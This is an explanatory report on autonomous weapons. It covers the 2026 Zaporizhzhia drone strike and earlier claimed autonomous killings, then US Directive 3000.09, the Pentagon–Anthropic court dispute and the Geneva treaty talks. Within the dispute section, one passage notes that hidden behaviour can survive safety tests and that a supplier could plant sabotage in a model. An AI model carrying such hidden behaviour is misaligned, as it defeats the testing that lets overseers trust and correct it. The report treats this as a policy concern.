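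Investigators found that the drones contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia makes for robots and computer vision. It costs a few hundred dollars. The Insider reported that Nvidia recognised the module in the reporters' photographs and said that it does not sell the product in Russia but cannot trace what resellers do with it. Ukrainian military intelligence reported the same module in a new Russian cruise missile in August. A Jetson is powerful enough to recognise objects in video, but a drone could also use one only for navigation.

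The module was unencrypted, so the investigators could read its files. They found pictures of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera's view to stay on course. They said the code showed what kinds of object the software could recognise and attack, including propane tanks. The code is the most important evidence, because the other findings would also fit a drone that flew itself to a point someone had chosen in advance.

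All of this evidence comes from the Ukrainian side. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two drones that had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia module in each. But Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article. That drone was probably like the others, since they attacked the same city in the same way. Beskrestnov had also reported similar wreckage, with a camera and a small computer but no antenna, before anybody died at the station, when Ukraine had less reason to make the drones look autonomous.

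Even so, the code shows only what the software could do. To find out what it did in the last seconds of this flight, investigators would need the camera's pictures and the labels the software attached to them. Very likely nobody was controlling the drone, and its software was probably meant to pick the final target. It is not known whether the software had picked a target before the drone crashed.

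### Who decided what

According to Ukrainian experts' reconstruction of the attack, people made most of the decisions. The attackers chose the city, the petrol station and the launch time, and sent the drones in waves. Developers had decided earlier which objects the model should learn to recognise. The software had to follow the route, find a propane tank near the end of it and steer into the tank.

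That left the drone little to choose. A propane tank at a petrol station doesn't move, so planners could have marked it on a satellite photograph. If the station had only one tank, they in effect selected it when they chose the station and the type of object. On this reading, the recognition software was there mainly to correct an aiming error, because a drone that navigates by comparing pictures of the ground may be off by more than the width of a tank.

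The drone would still count as an autonomous weapon, and it differed from an FPV drone whose pilot has locked on to a truck. The pilot sees the truck and its surroundings a minute or less before impact. The planners of this strike may have seen a photograph of the station that was days or months old, which could show where the tank was but not who would be standing beside the pumps.

### Which failure killed three people

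The drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached the tank, spreading shrapnel around the area, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). The Insider reports that the drone could not get around a building near the station. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer who wants new rules for such weapons, writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) that civilians were sheltering nearby.

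The crash therefore determined where the drone exploded and probably who died. But if the drone had flown perfectly, it would have hit a propane tank at a petrol station where people were present, and the fire might have killed more people. In a hypothetical example, a drone that reaches a tank kills five people on average and one that crashes on the way kills one. Ten drones would then kill 26 people if four reached a tank, and 46 if better navigation brought nine of them to one.

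The choice of target is a better explanation. A petrol station can be a lawful target if it supplies military vehicles and its destruction brings a definite military advantage. The public accounts give no such reason for this attack. Even if there was one, Russia would have had to weigh the advantage against the likely harm to customers. On 9 July a Russian drone set fire to another petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing one person and wounding three, UNN reported.

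Russia also did not need autonomy to harm civilians in Zaporizhzhia. RBC-Ukraine reported that in the four days before the strike, jet-powered drones damaged a meat-processing plant, a drone killed an employee at a parcel office, and guided bombs killed a person at another business. Further strikes damaged a block of flats. If people directed those weapons in the usual way, human control did not protect the people in these buildings.

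Autonomy may have contributed in less direct ways. A drone without a radio link is immune to the jamming that would cut off a pilot, and is harder to detect, so more such drones may reach a city. It also meant that nobody could call off this attack after seeing people at the station. A careful crew might have turned the drone away, but the people who sent waves of drones at petrol stations probably expected customers to be there and might not have called it off.

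The technology was also immature, and Russia tested it over an inhabited city. Besides the drone that hit the wall, several failed to explode. Tests on a range with empty buildings would have shown that the drone could not avoid a wall. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes the Molniya as typical of Russian practice, in which civilian engineers experiment quickly and the state expands production only after a design has worked in battle. Developers learn fast this way, but people in Zaporizhzhia bore the risk of each fault.

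All three causes contributed to the deaths, but the decision to attack the station mattered most. Without it, neither a navigation fault nor a wrong choice by the software would have put these people in danger.

### Earlier claims of autonomous killing

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the Zaporizhzhia strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) similarly limits the claim to deaths that Russia inflicted. Some reports went further and called the strike the first time a weapon run by AI had killed anyone, but there were already reports of autonomous attacks in Libya and eastern Ukraine.

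In Libya in 2020, forces of the Tripoli government, with Turkish support, were driving back those of General Khalifa Haftar. In its *Letter dated 8 March 2021*, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported that uncrewed combat aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down convoys and retreating fighters. The International Committee of the Red Cross reprints the passage in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish loitering munition, a drone that circles until it has a target and then dives into it.

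The "or" makes it unclear which weapon attacked whom. The panel also wrote that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". Terminal guidance also works without a link, but "find" implies that the Kargu-2 could look for its own targets. The passage doesn't describe any particular attack in which it did.

Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) took the panel to imply that soldiers had probably died. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), from the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre for the law of war, notes that the panel did not say this with certainty. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. STM had an obvious interest in denying this, but the panel's wording is too vague to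 disprove the denial.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a 2024 test near Bakhmut at an event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy. The story came out on 10 June 2026. Ten small drones cut their radio links, searched for targets and attacked what they found. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that they killed at least two soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a contested town west of Bakhmut, around the middle of 2024.

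AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy on the mode his company used: "Everything it sees will be killed." He also said the drones sent back no video and his company had not repeated the trial. Any count of the dead must therefore have come from another source, such as a second drone or soldiers who later reached the spot. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and officially it fields no weapons that select and attack targets without a person.

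The claim depends on Kokhanovskyy's word alone. He sells drones and might gain from a reputation for advanced ones, though a salesman would be unlikely to stress that the company tried this only once. The claim is technically plausible, because products on the Ukrainian market could already detect infantry and vehicles.

| | Libya, 2020 | Near Bakhmut, 2024 | Zaporizhzhia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
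| Who reported it | UN experts | A Ukrainian drone maker | Ukrainian investigators |
| Physical evidence of autonomy | None in the key passage | None made public | Similar drones with computers and no antennas; code read by investigators |
| Deaths | Uncertain | At least two soldiers, reportedly | Three civilians, whose names are public |
| What the software had to choose | Unclear | Anything it detected in an area | A propane tank at one petrol station |
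| Main doubt | Whether any attack was autonomous | Whether it happened as described | Whether the software had chosen a target before the crash |

Autonomous drones may also have caused deaths that nobody recorded. The V2U, an older Russian drone, also has no parts for communicating with an operator. CSIS reports that V2U drones have been seen choosing targets independently and coordinating in groups using visual markings. *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, a BBC article, quotes Beskrestnov on another captured Russian drone that could find and attack targets by itself. If Russia used such drones regularly, Zaporizhzhia may be only the first case in which investigators could link one to particular victims.

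The drones in the Bakhmut test apparently had far more autonomy than the one in Zaporizhzhia, yet the reported victims near Bakhmut were soldiers, while those in Zaporizhzhia were civilians. The number of civilians nearby can matter more than how autonomous a drone is. Even in a front-line area without civilians, a drone that attacks every person it detects raises legal problems, because it would also attack wounded or surrendering soldiers, who are protected by law.

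### Ukraine's tests in Crimea

Ukraine has continued to test AI targeting. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told The New York Times that the armed forces were testing AI systems that select targets independently in Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014. NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* dates the interview to 31 July and quotes him as saying that robots should do the fighting whenever possible. This is an understandable aim for a country short of soldiers.

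Meduza adds that nobody has reported deaths from these tests, but that is weak evidence that there were none. Russia controls the peninsula, independent investigators would struggle to reach a crash site, and drones without a link send back no video. Civilians live in Crimea, so the risk depends heavily on where Ukraine sends the drones and what it allows them to attack. Fedorov's disclosure shows that Ukraine is testing the kind of weapon it officially does not field, but not that such weapons are in general use.

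### Responsibility for an attack nobody watched

A pilot's video can show investigators what the pilot saw before an attack, but a drone without a link to an operator usually leaves no such record. Even the force that launched it may know no more about the attack than its enemy does. Small Wars Journal warns that without video or operator logs, violations become harder to prove and easier to deny.

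Investigators learned as much as they did about the Zaporizhzhia strike because some of the drones failed to explode and their files were unencrypted. Russia could correct both flaws in the next version. The recovered files contain more evidence of people's decisions than of the software's. They indicate where planners sent the drones and what objects the developers wanted them to attack, but they don't include the camera's last view. The plan may be more useful than that view for judging the people responsible.

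Castellanos-Jankiewicz doubts that existing law can handle such cases. He writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", so it is unclear who intended the deaths. Because international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, he thinks a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if a weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it. Once jamming cuts the link, only the decisions the operators made before the launch can count against them, and they never saw the actual target.

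Others reply that whoever launches the weapon remains responsible for what it does and for taking precautions beforehand. This answer fits the Zaporizhzhia strike well. An artillery crew often can't see its victims either, but it is responsible for where it aims. The people who planned this attack chose a place where civilians buy fuel and an object that can burn fiercely. Even without knowing that Bubynets would be there, they could expect that somebody probably would. Under the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, people intend a result if they know it will follow in the ordinary course of events. Deaths at a petrol station under attack could meet that test, even if the drone explodes a few metres short.

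Castellanos-Jankiewicz also argues that AI weapons can adapt in ways their designers did not foresee. That applies less to this drone, whose reported task was to recognise a fixed class of object. Its known failure was also ordinary, since anyone who sends an experimental aircraft into a city should expect that it may hit a building.

The reply is weaker when a careful force makes a mistake. Suppose a commander sends a well-tested drone to look for tanks on a road in an evacuated area, and it kills a farmer on a tractor. The commander did not intend this and may have had no reason to expect it, so a criminal case against the commander would probably fail. The state can still be responsible for a breach without proof that any individual intended it, but somebody has to establish that there was a breach. Without video, investigators may be unable to tell whether the software mistook the tractor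 for a tank or the drone missed a real tank nearby.

Small Wars Journal lists the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander and the state as parties who might be responsible. Each can blame another; for example, the manufacturer can say that the commander used the drone in the wrong conditions, and the commander can say that the manufacturer promised it would recognise a tank.

Records from before the launch would settle part of such a dispute. They could include the area and target types the commander allowed, the software version, and its error rates in similar terrain and weather. If the commander did not know how often the software mistook tractors for tanks, the launch itself may have breached the duty to take precautions, whatever the camera later recorded. These records can stay on the ground, so the explosion does not destroy them. An outside investigator would still need the power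 to obtain them, and Russia is unlikely to hand over its plan for the Zaporizhzhia attack. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants a treaty that places enforceable duties on states and makes companies liable for the weapons of this kind that they build.

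## US rules on autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The main US policy requiring tests of autonomous weapons before use is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Without such tests, investigators cannot find out how often a drone's software mistakes tractors for tanks. The directive covers weapons but leaves out most software that advises people about targets. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, went to court after failing to agree on whether a supplier may rule out lawful uses of its product.

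### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by who selects the target. A weapon that selects its own targets counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon should engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not all tanks of a certain model, so a weapon that searches for any tank of that model counts as autonomous.

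Both kinds of weapon must be designed to let the people in charge of them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. A commander who decides where to send a weapon, for how long and against what type of target may have exercised enough judgment. Some flexibility makes sense, because defending a ship against missiles leaves less time for thought than attacking a building in a city. But it means the officials who approve a weapon also decide how strict the standard is.

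Both kinds of weapon must also go through realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. Testers need "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its operators intended, and that if it can't, it will break off or ask for new instructions. They must test it again after software changes, and the service that owns it must watch for changes in the environment that call for more testing. These rules address distribution shift on paper, but the directive sets no maximum failure rate. It has an under secretary oversee work on minimum reliability thresholds, and it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels".

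Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Before approving fielding, the officials must verify the test results, the training, the legal review and a plan for monitoring. A later version with substantially different algorithms, targets or operating conditions needs a new review.

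The deputy secretary of defense can waive this senior review if there is an urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the separate duty to test, but a commander in a hurry may find it hard to get thorough testing done.

Outsiders cannot tell how strictly the Pentagon applies the process. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. Perhaps no weapon had needed a review, or the reviews were secret. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision made the process easier to follow, with a flowchart and a working group to help officials, but added no major new limits.

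### Which weapons and software the directive covers

The table applies the directive's definitions to systems like those in the earlier cases. The Pentagon's lawyers might classify some of them differently.

| System | Category | Must pass the directive's tests | Needs senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that searches an area for any tank | Autonomous | Yes | Yes |
| FPV drone that follows a truck its pilot has marked | Semi-autonomous | Yes | No |
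| Patriot in automatic mode, defending a base against missiles | Autonomous, with an operator supervising | Yes | No |
| Software that ranks targets for an officer | Usually not a weapon system | No | No |
| Landmine | Outside the directive | No | No |
| Cyber weapon that selects its own targets | Outside the directive | No | No |

Patriot is exempt from the senior review because the rules exclude supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks. These weapons may select equipment, such as missiles and aircraft, as targets, but not people. The exemption is reasonable because a crew may have only seconds to respond. But Patriot was being used for this kind of defense in 2003 when it killed three friendly aircrew. The military must still test the weapon and train its operators, and the Army had fallen short on both.

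The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia would be harder to classify. It was autonomous if its planners set it to find any propane tank, but it might count as semi-autonomous if they had selected one particular tank for the software to find. The directive treats some homing missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that their operators try to ensure the sensor will find only the chosen target. One drone could therefore need approval from senior officials while an identical one did not, depending on how their planners meant to use them.

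The exclusion of software that is not part of a weapon system matters more for the cases in Gaza and Minab. The directive covers weapons whose own software finds and ranks targets for an operator, but it probably doesn't cover a separate program that draws up a target list, even if an officer can send the list straight to the artillery. Before the Minab strike, some staff assumed that Maven could detect old data. If the directive doesn't cover Maven, it did not require anyone to test that assumption.

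Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, defends a similar boundary in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. He says the critical distinction is whether AI supports or controls the process of finding and striking targets, and that commanders must keep "appropriate human judgment" in either case. But the directive enforces this standard only for weapons, not for software that supports the process.

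The directive has excluded cyber weapons since 2012. Michael Horowitz, who ran the relevant Pentagon office in 2023 and co-wrote the paper on the aircraft-identification experiments, said other policies governed those weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Early prototypes can also avoid senior review, because the directive first requires approval before formal development and does not count experiments as fielding.

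The 2023 definitions apparently still applied in July 2026, when Tan argued for updating them in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The Pentagon's wider approach to AI had changed by then. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new strategy that called for adopting AI at "wartime speed", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. The strategy also directed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic was already refusing such a clause.

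### How the dispute began

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a history that the two sides largely accept. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

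These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it had no technical way to enforce them. If the Pentagon had broken the limits, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a leak or the news.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on a new Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic thought that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. It also thought that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers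 had not foreseen when they wrote the existing laws.

Amodei wrote that the proposals came from knowing how the models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". Lin's order cites no failure rate from these emails. In independent tests, Claude Opus 4.6 made much worse decisions on Li and colleagues' tactical problems when most of the information was missing, which gives his concern some support. Those were written problems, so they do not show how often Claude would choose the wrong target if it controlled a weapon. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would contradict its values, so a more reliable model might not have ended the disagreement.

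Neither limit would have prevented Claude's use in Maven, where officers formally approved the targets. Amodei said publicly that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. Like the directive, Anthropic's terms restricted autonomous weapons much more tightly than software that advises people whom to attack.

### From ultimatum to designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that other suppliers had never raised them and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security and shutting it out of military work. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential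 and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth ordered the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Government lawyers later conceded that he had no legal authority for that ban. On 28 February the United States attacked Iran using Maven, which still included Claude.

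Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic, also wrote the four-page memorandum that justified the designation. He wrote that the risk was growing because Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, wanted an "approval role" in operations, attacked the Pentagon through the press, and had questioned the use of its model during active operations. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

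The "approval role" is the most serious of these complaints, because no commander can wait for a company's permission during a battle. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. The question about the use of Claude concerned the 3 January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to press reports that Anthropic submitted in its appeal. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

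### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had made separate designations under two laws, according to an appeal brief by Anthropic (2026). Lin suspended one designation in March, but the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the other. MeriTalk reported that, for the time being, Anthropic could not take Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies, and defence contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

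| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
| Does the law require bad intent? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
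| Outcome | Anthropic won on most claims | The designation stands |

The government first told Lin that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it could not reach a model once it was running on Pentagon systems, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. The government then argued that Anthropic might hide harmful behaviour in a future version. Lin found no reason to expect this of Anthropic more than of other suppliers, and noted that the Pentagon and outside companies test each new model before use. She also ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. The ruling left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from another supplier.

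Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the fullest account of the appeals ruling. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law concerns a supplier's actions, whatever its motives. Anthropic shapes each version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon cannot use the same version forever, so it would have to keep accepting new versions from a company that had refused to allow some of the Pentagon's lawful uses. The judges also held that the Pentagon's failure to give earlier notice did no harm, because Anthropic had since argued its case and lost.

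Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that the law covers only deceptive or subversive acts, because it mentions manipulation alongside sabotage and malicious changes, and that a company openly enforcing its terms does nothing of that kind. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The rulings are compatible because they interpret two different laws, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with how Lin read the narrower one. But the rulings conflict on motive. Michael's memorandum partly supports both courts, because it lists the contract terms first but also complains about Anthropic's statements to the press. The refused term is enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth told contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. Lin's finding of retaliation is more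 convincing on that point.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

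### Who should decide on a use

Anthropic's case depends partly on the difference between what the law allows and what the model can do reliably. No law sets a maximum error rate for a language model that selects targets. The developer has usually tested the model more than any customer has, so it may be the first to know that a use is unsafe. If the government can punish a developer for refusing such a use, other developers have a reason to keep quiet about their doubts. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies made a similar argument to Lin's court, warning that the designation would discourage debate among those who best understand the technology.

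But Anthropic did not know how often Claude would fail in war either. A failure rate depends on the task and the conditions, and Anthropic could not see what the military was using Claude for. The Pentagon knew the conditions but not how Anthropic had trained the model. The two could have measured the failure rate together by testing Claude on a specific task in realistic conditions. This would have been more useful than arguing over a clause that covered every lawful task. It would have settled the question of reliability but not Anthropic's objection on grounds of values.

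The government's supporters base their case on democratic accountability. Joel Thayer, in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. A different executive might refuse to support a war that Congress and most voters wanted, and people who approve of Anthropic's two limits might not like those set by another company.

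This argument is strongest when the military depends on one supplier and cannot replace it quickly. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied in court that the government could decline to buy a model that failed to meet its needs. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, and Hegseth had said that there were many. If Hegseth was right, Anthropic's refusal inconvenienced the Pentagon but did not give the company a veto, because the Pentagon could have ended the contract.

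Accountability also does not guarantee reliability. The directive repeats a Pentagon principle from 2020 that AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested for them. A contract for any lawful use does not breach this principle, because the Pentagon can still limit itself to what it has tested. But the directive is Pentagon policy, not law, so the Pentagon could relax it without asking Congress. A use it had previously ruled out could then fall within the contract.

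The worry about a supplier who can change its model is technically sound, because hidden behaviour can survive standard safety tests. Testing each new version would therefore not reliably expose deliberate sabotage, and Lin may have trusted such tests too much. But a supplier that accepts every contract term could also plant hidden behaviour, or employ someone who does. The Pentagon would reduce this risk more by keeping an approved version until the next one has passed its tests, and by having a second supplier ready. Early in the dispute, Lawfare accepted that the government had some reason to doubt Anthropic's reliability as a supplier, but found serious legal faults in the designation.

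### Other laboratories and Congress

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". Amodei is a competitor, so this is weak evidence about what the deal contains. Hegseth said other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, which suggests that they accepted broader terms, but he was trying to persuade Anthropic to give way. Some employees of two suppliers, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic against the government in the D.C. Circuit.

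The other laboratories' terms may not last, whatever they are. The January strategy requires an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, and suppliers have now seen what can happen if they refuse. To defend its limits, Anthropic had to give up a large customer and go to court, which a smaller company might not survive.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to set limits by law. Its proposal, which is not a bill, would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the minimum, and it would not apply to defensive systems that must react faster. Five seconds is enough to stop an obvious mistake but rarely enough to investigate a doubtful target. The officer in Gaza who spent 20 seconds on each name, four times as long, still thought he added nothing.

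The group's other proposal is more promising. Before winning a contract, a supplier would have to document how it tested its system, what data it used to train it, how the system is known to fail and which uses are appropriate. Officials would then have a written warning like Amodei's before they came to depend on the product. Congress could also turn the directive's testing duties into law and extend them to software that recommends targets. An "any lawful use" clause would then no longer allow the Pentagon to skip those tests.

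## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

An act of Congress would bind only American forces. Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have tried to agree on limits on every country's autonomous weapons. In November 2026, most of them wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty, but Russia and the United States objected, and the conference ended with a weaker mandate.

### The Convention and its consensus rule

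The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which states adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. The Convention is only a framework. Løvold (2026) explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that its five protocols contain the detailed limits, each for one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. A protocol binds only the states that join it.

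The Convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. This rule helps keep the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel in the talks, since none of them can be outvoted. It also lets the most reluctant of them determine how fast the talks progress.

In 2023 the members instructed a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The experts could list what a treaty might contain but had no authority to decide whether there should be one. They met for 30 days over three years. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a single draft and revised it as the talks went on.

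### A ban on some weapons and rules for the rest

Most states favour a two-part approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December 2025, shows how this could work. It applies to a weapon that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator", even if a person has set the type of target beforehand.

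In September the chair recorded his interpretation of a later version of this definition. He said that whether a system meets it depends on what the system can do, regardless of what its makers designed it for. Like the US directive, his interpretation treats a weapon that searches for a whole class of targets as autonomous, but not one sent against a particular formation.

The December draft would prohibit three things: weapons that nobody can use lawfully, attacks on civilians, and any use of an autonomous weapon whose effects the users cannot anticipate and limit. A state that already accepts the law of war gives up little by agreeing to the first two. The third also derives from existing law, but it would have more effect in practice, and it comes closer than any other clause to banning immature weapons. For example, a force that had tested a tank-hunting drone only in summer could not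 fly it in winter.

For weapons that remain legal, the draft sets out duties to conduct legal reviews, test the weapons in realistic simulations, train their users and reduce automation bias.

The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes two further limits in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The first is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because such weapons would endanger wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians, and because police forces or armed groups might acquire them. The second would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Unlike a tank, a bus may be a lawful target while it carries troops in the morning and a civilian vehicle again by the afternoon.

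Both limits would be easy to apply to the earlier cases. A propane tank at a petrol station is not military by nature, so the attack in Zaporizhzhia would have been illegal if software chose the target, whatever the planners expected. The drones that reportedly attacked everything they detected near Bakhmut would have broken the ban on targeting people. But the limits would also put some armies at a disadvantage, because an army short of soldiers could not use autonomous drones against infantry or ordinary supply trucks, even on a front line that civilians had left.

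### What human control would require of a commander

Nearly every state in the talks accepts that people should keep some control over autonomous weapons, but their proposed wordings differ in how much a commander would have to do. Suppose a commander sends a drone to hunt tanks for 30 minutes along a road in an evacuated area, where jamming will prevent anyone from watching it or calling it back.

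| Wording | Where it comes from | What the commander must do | The jammed drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | US Directive 3000.09 | Use a tested weapon and judge where, when and against what to send it | Allowed |
| "Control and human judgment" | The experts' report of September 2026 | Keep control, directly or indirectly, and make sure the attack is lawful | Probably allowed |
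| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | The December 2025 draft | Also limit the targets, area, duration and number of attacks, and ensure the weapon can be shut down or shuts itself down | Allowed if it disarms itself in time |
| "Meaningful human control" | The Red Cross and campaigners | Understand the weapon, direct it and be able to stop it | Depends on whether a timer counts as stopping it |

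The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. On a strict reading, a person must be able to call off the attack, so no force could send a drone where it expects jamming. The Red Cross does not seem to go that far. In its August paper, it relies on limits that a commander can set before launch and does not demand a constant radio link.

Those limits can protect people even when nobody is watching. If a civilian vehicle strays onto the road about once every five hours, the chance that one will arrive is 10 percent during a 30-minute flight but less than 2 percent during a five-minute one. However, a timer does not protect a farmer who arrives in the first minute. His safety depends on whether the software can tell a tractor from a tank, so a commander also needs the software's test results.

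"Context-appropriate" was controversial too, and delegations were still debating its meaning in September 2025 (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). A year later the experts dropped it and settled on "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the experts in their last week, had urged them to put "human" before both nouns. In the agreed phrase, "human" modifies only "judgment", so a government could argue that limits programmed into the weapon are sufficient control. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require "constant direct human control", according to the United Nations transcript.

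All four wordings can therefore be read as permitting the jammed drone. The list of measures attached to each phrase matters more than the phrase itself, and in September the experts shortened that list.

### What the experts cut in September 2026

The experts adopted their report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, after the chair proposed stopping the clock so the session could run past its deadline. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the report "significantly watered down". Delegates described the cuts at a preparatory meeting a few days later. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* provides an automatic transcript of that meeting.

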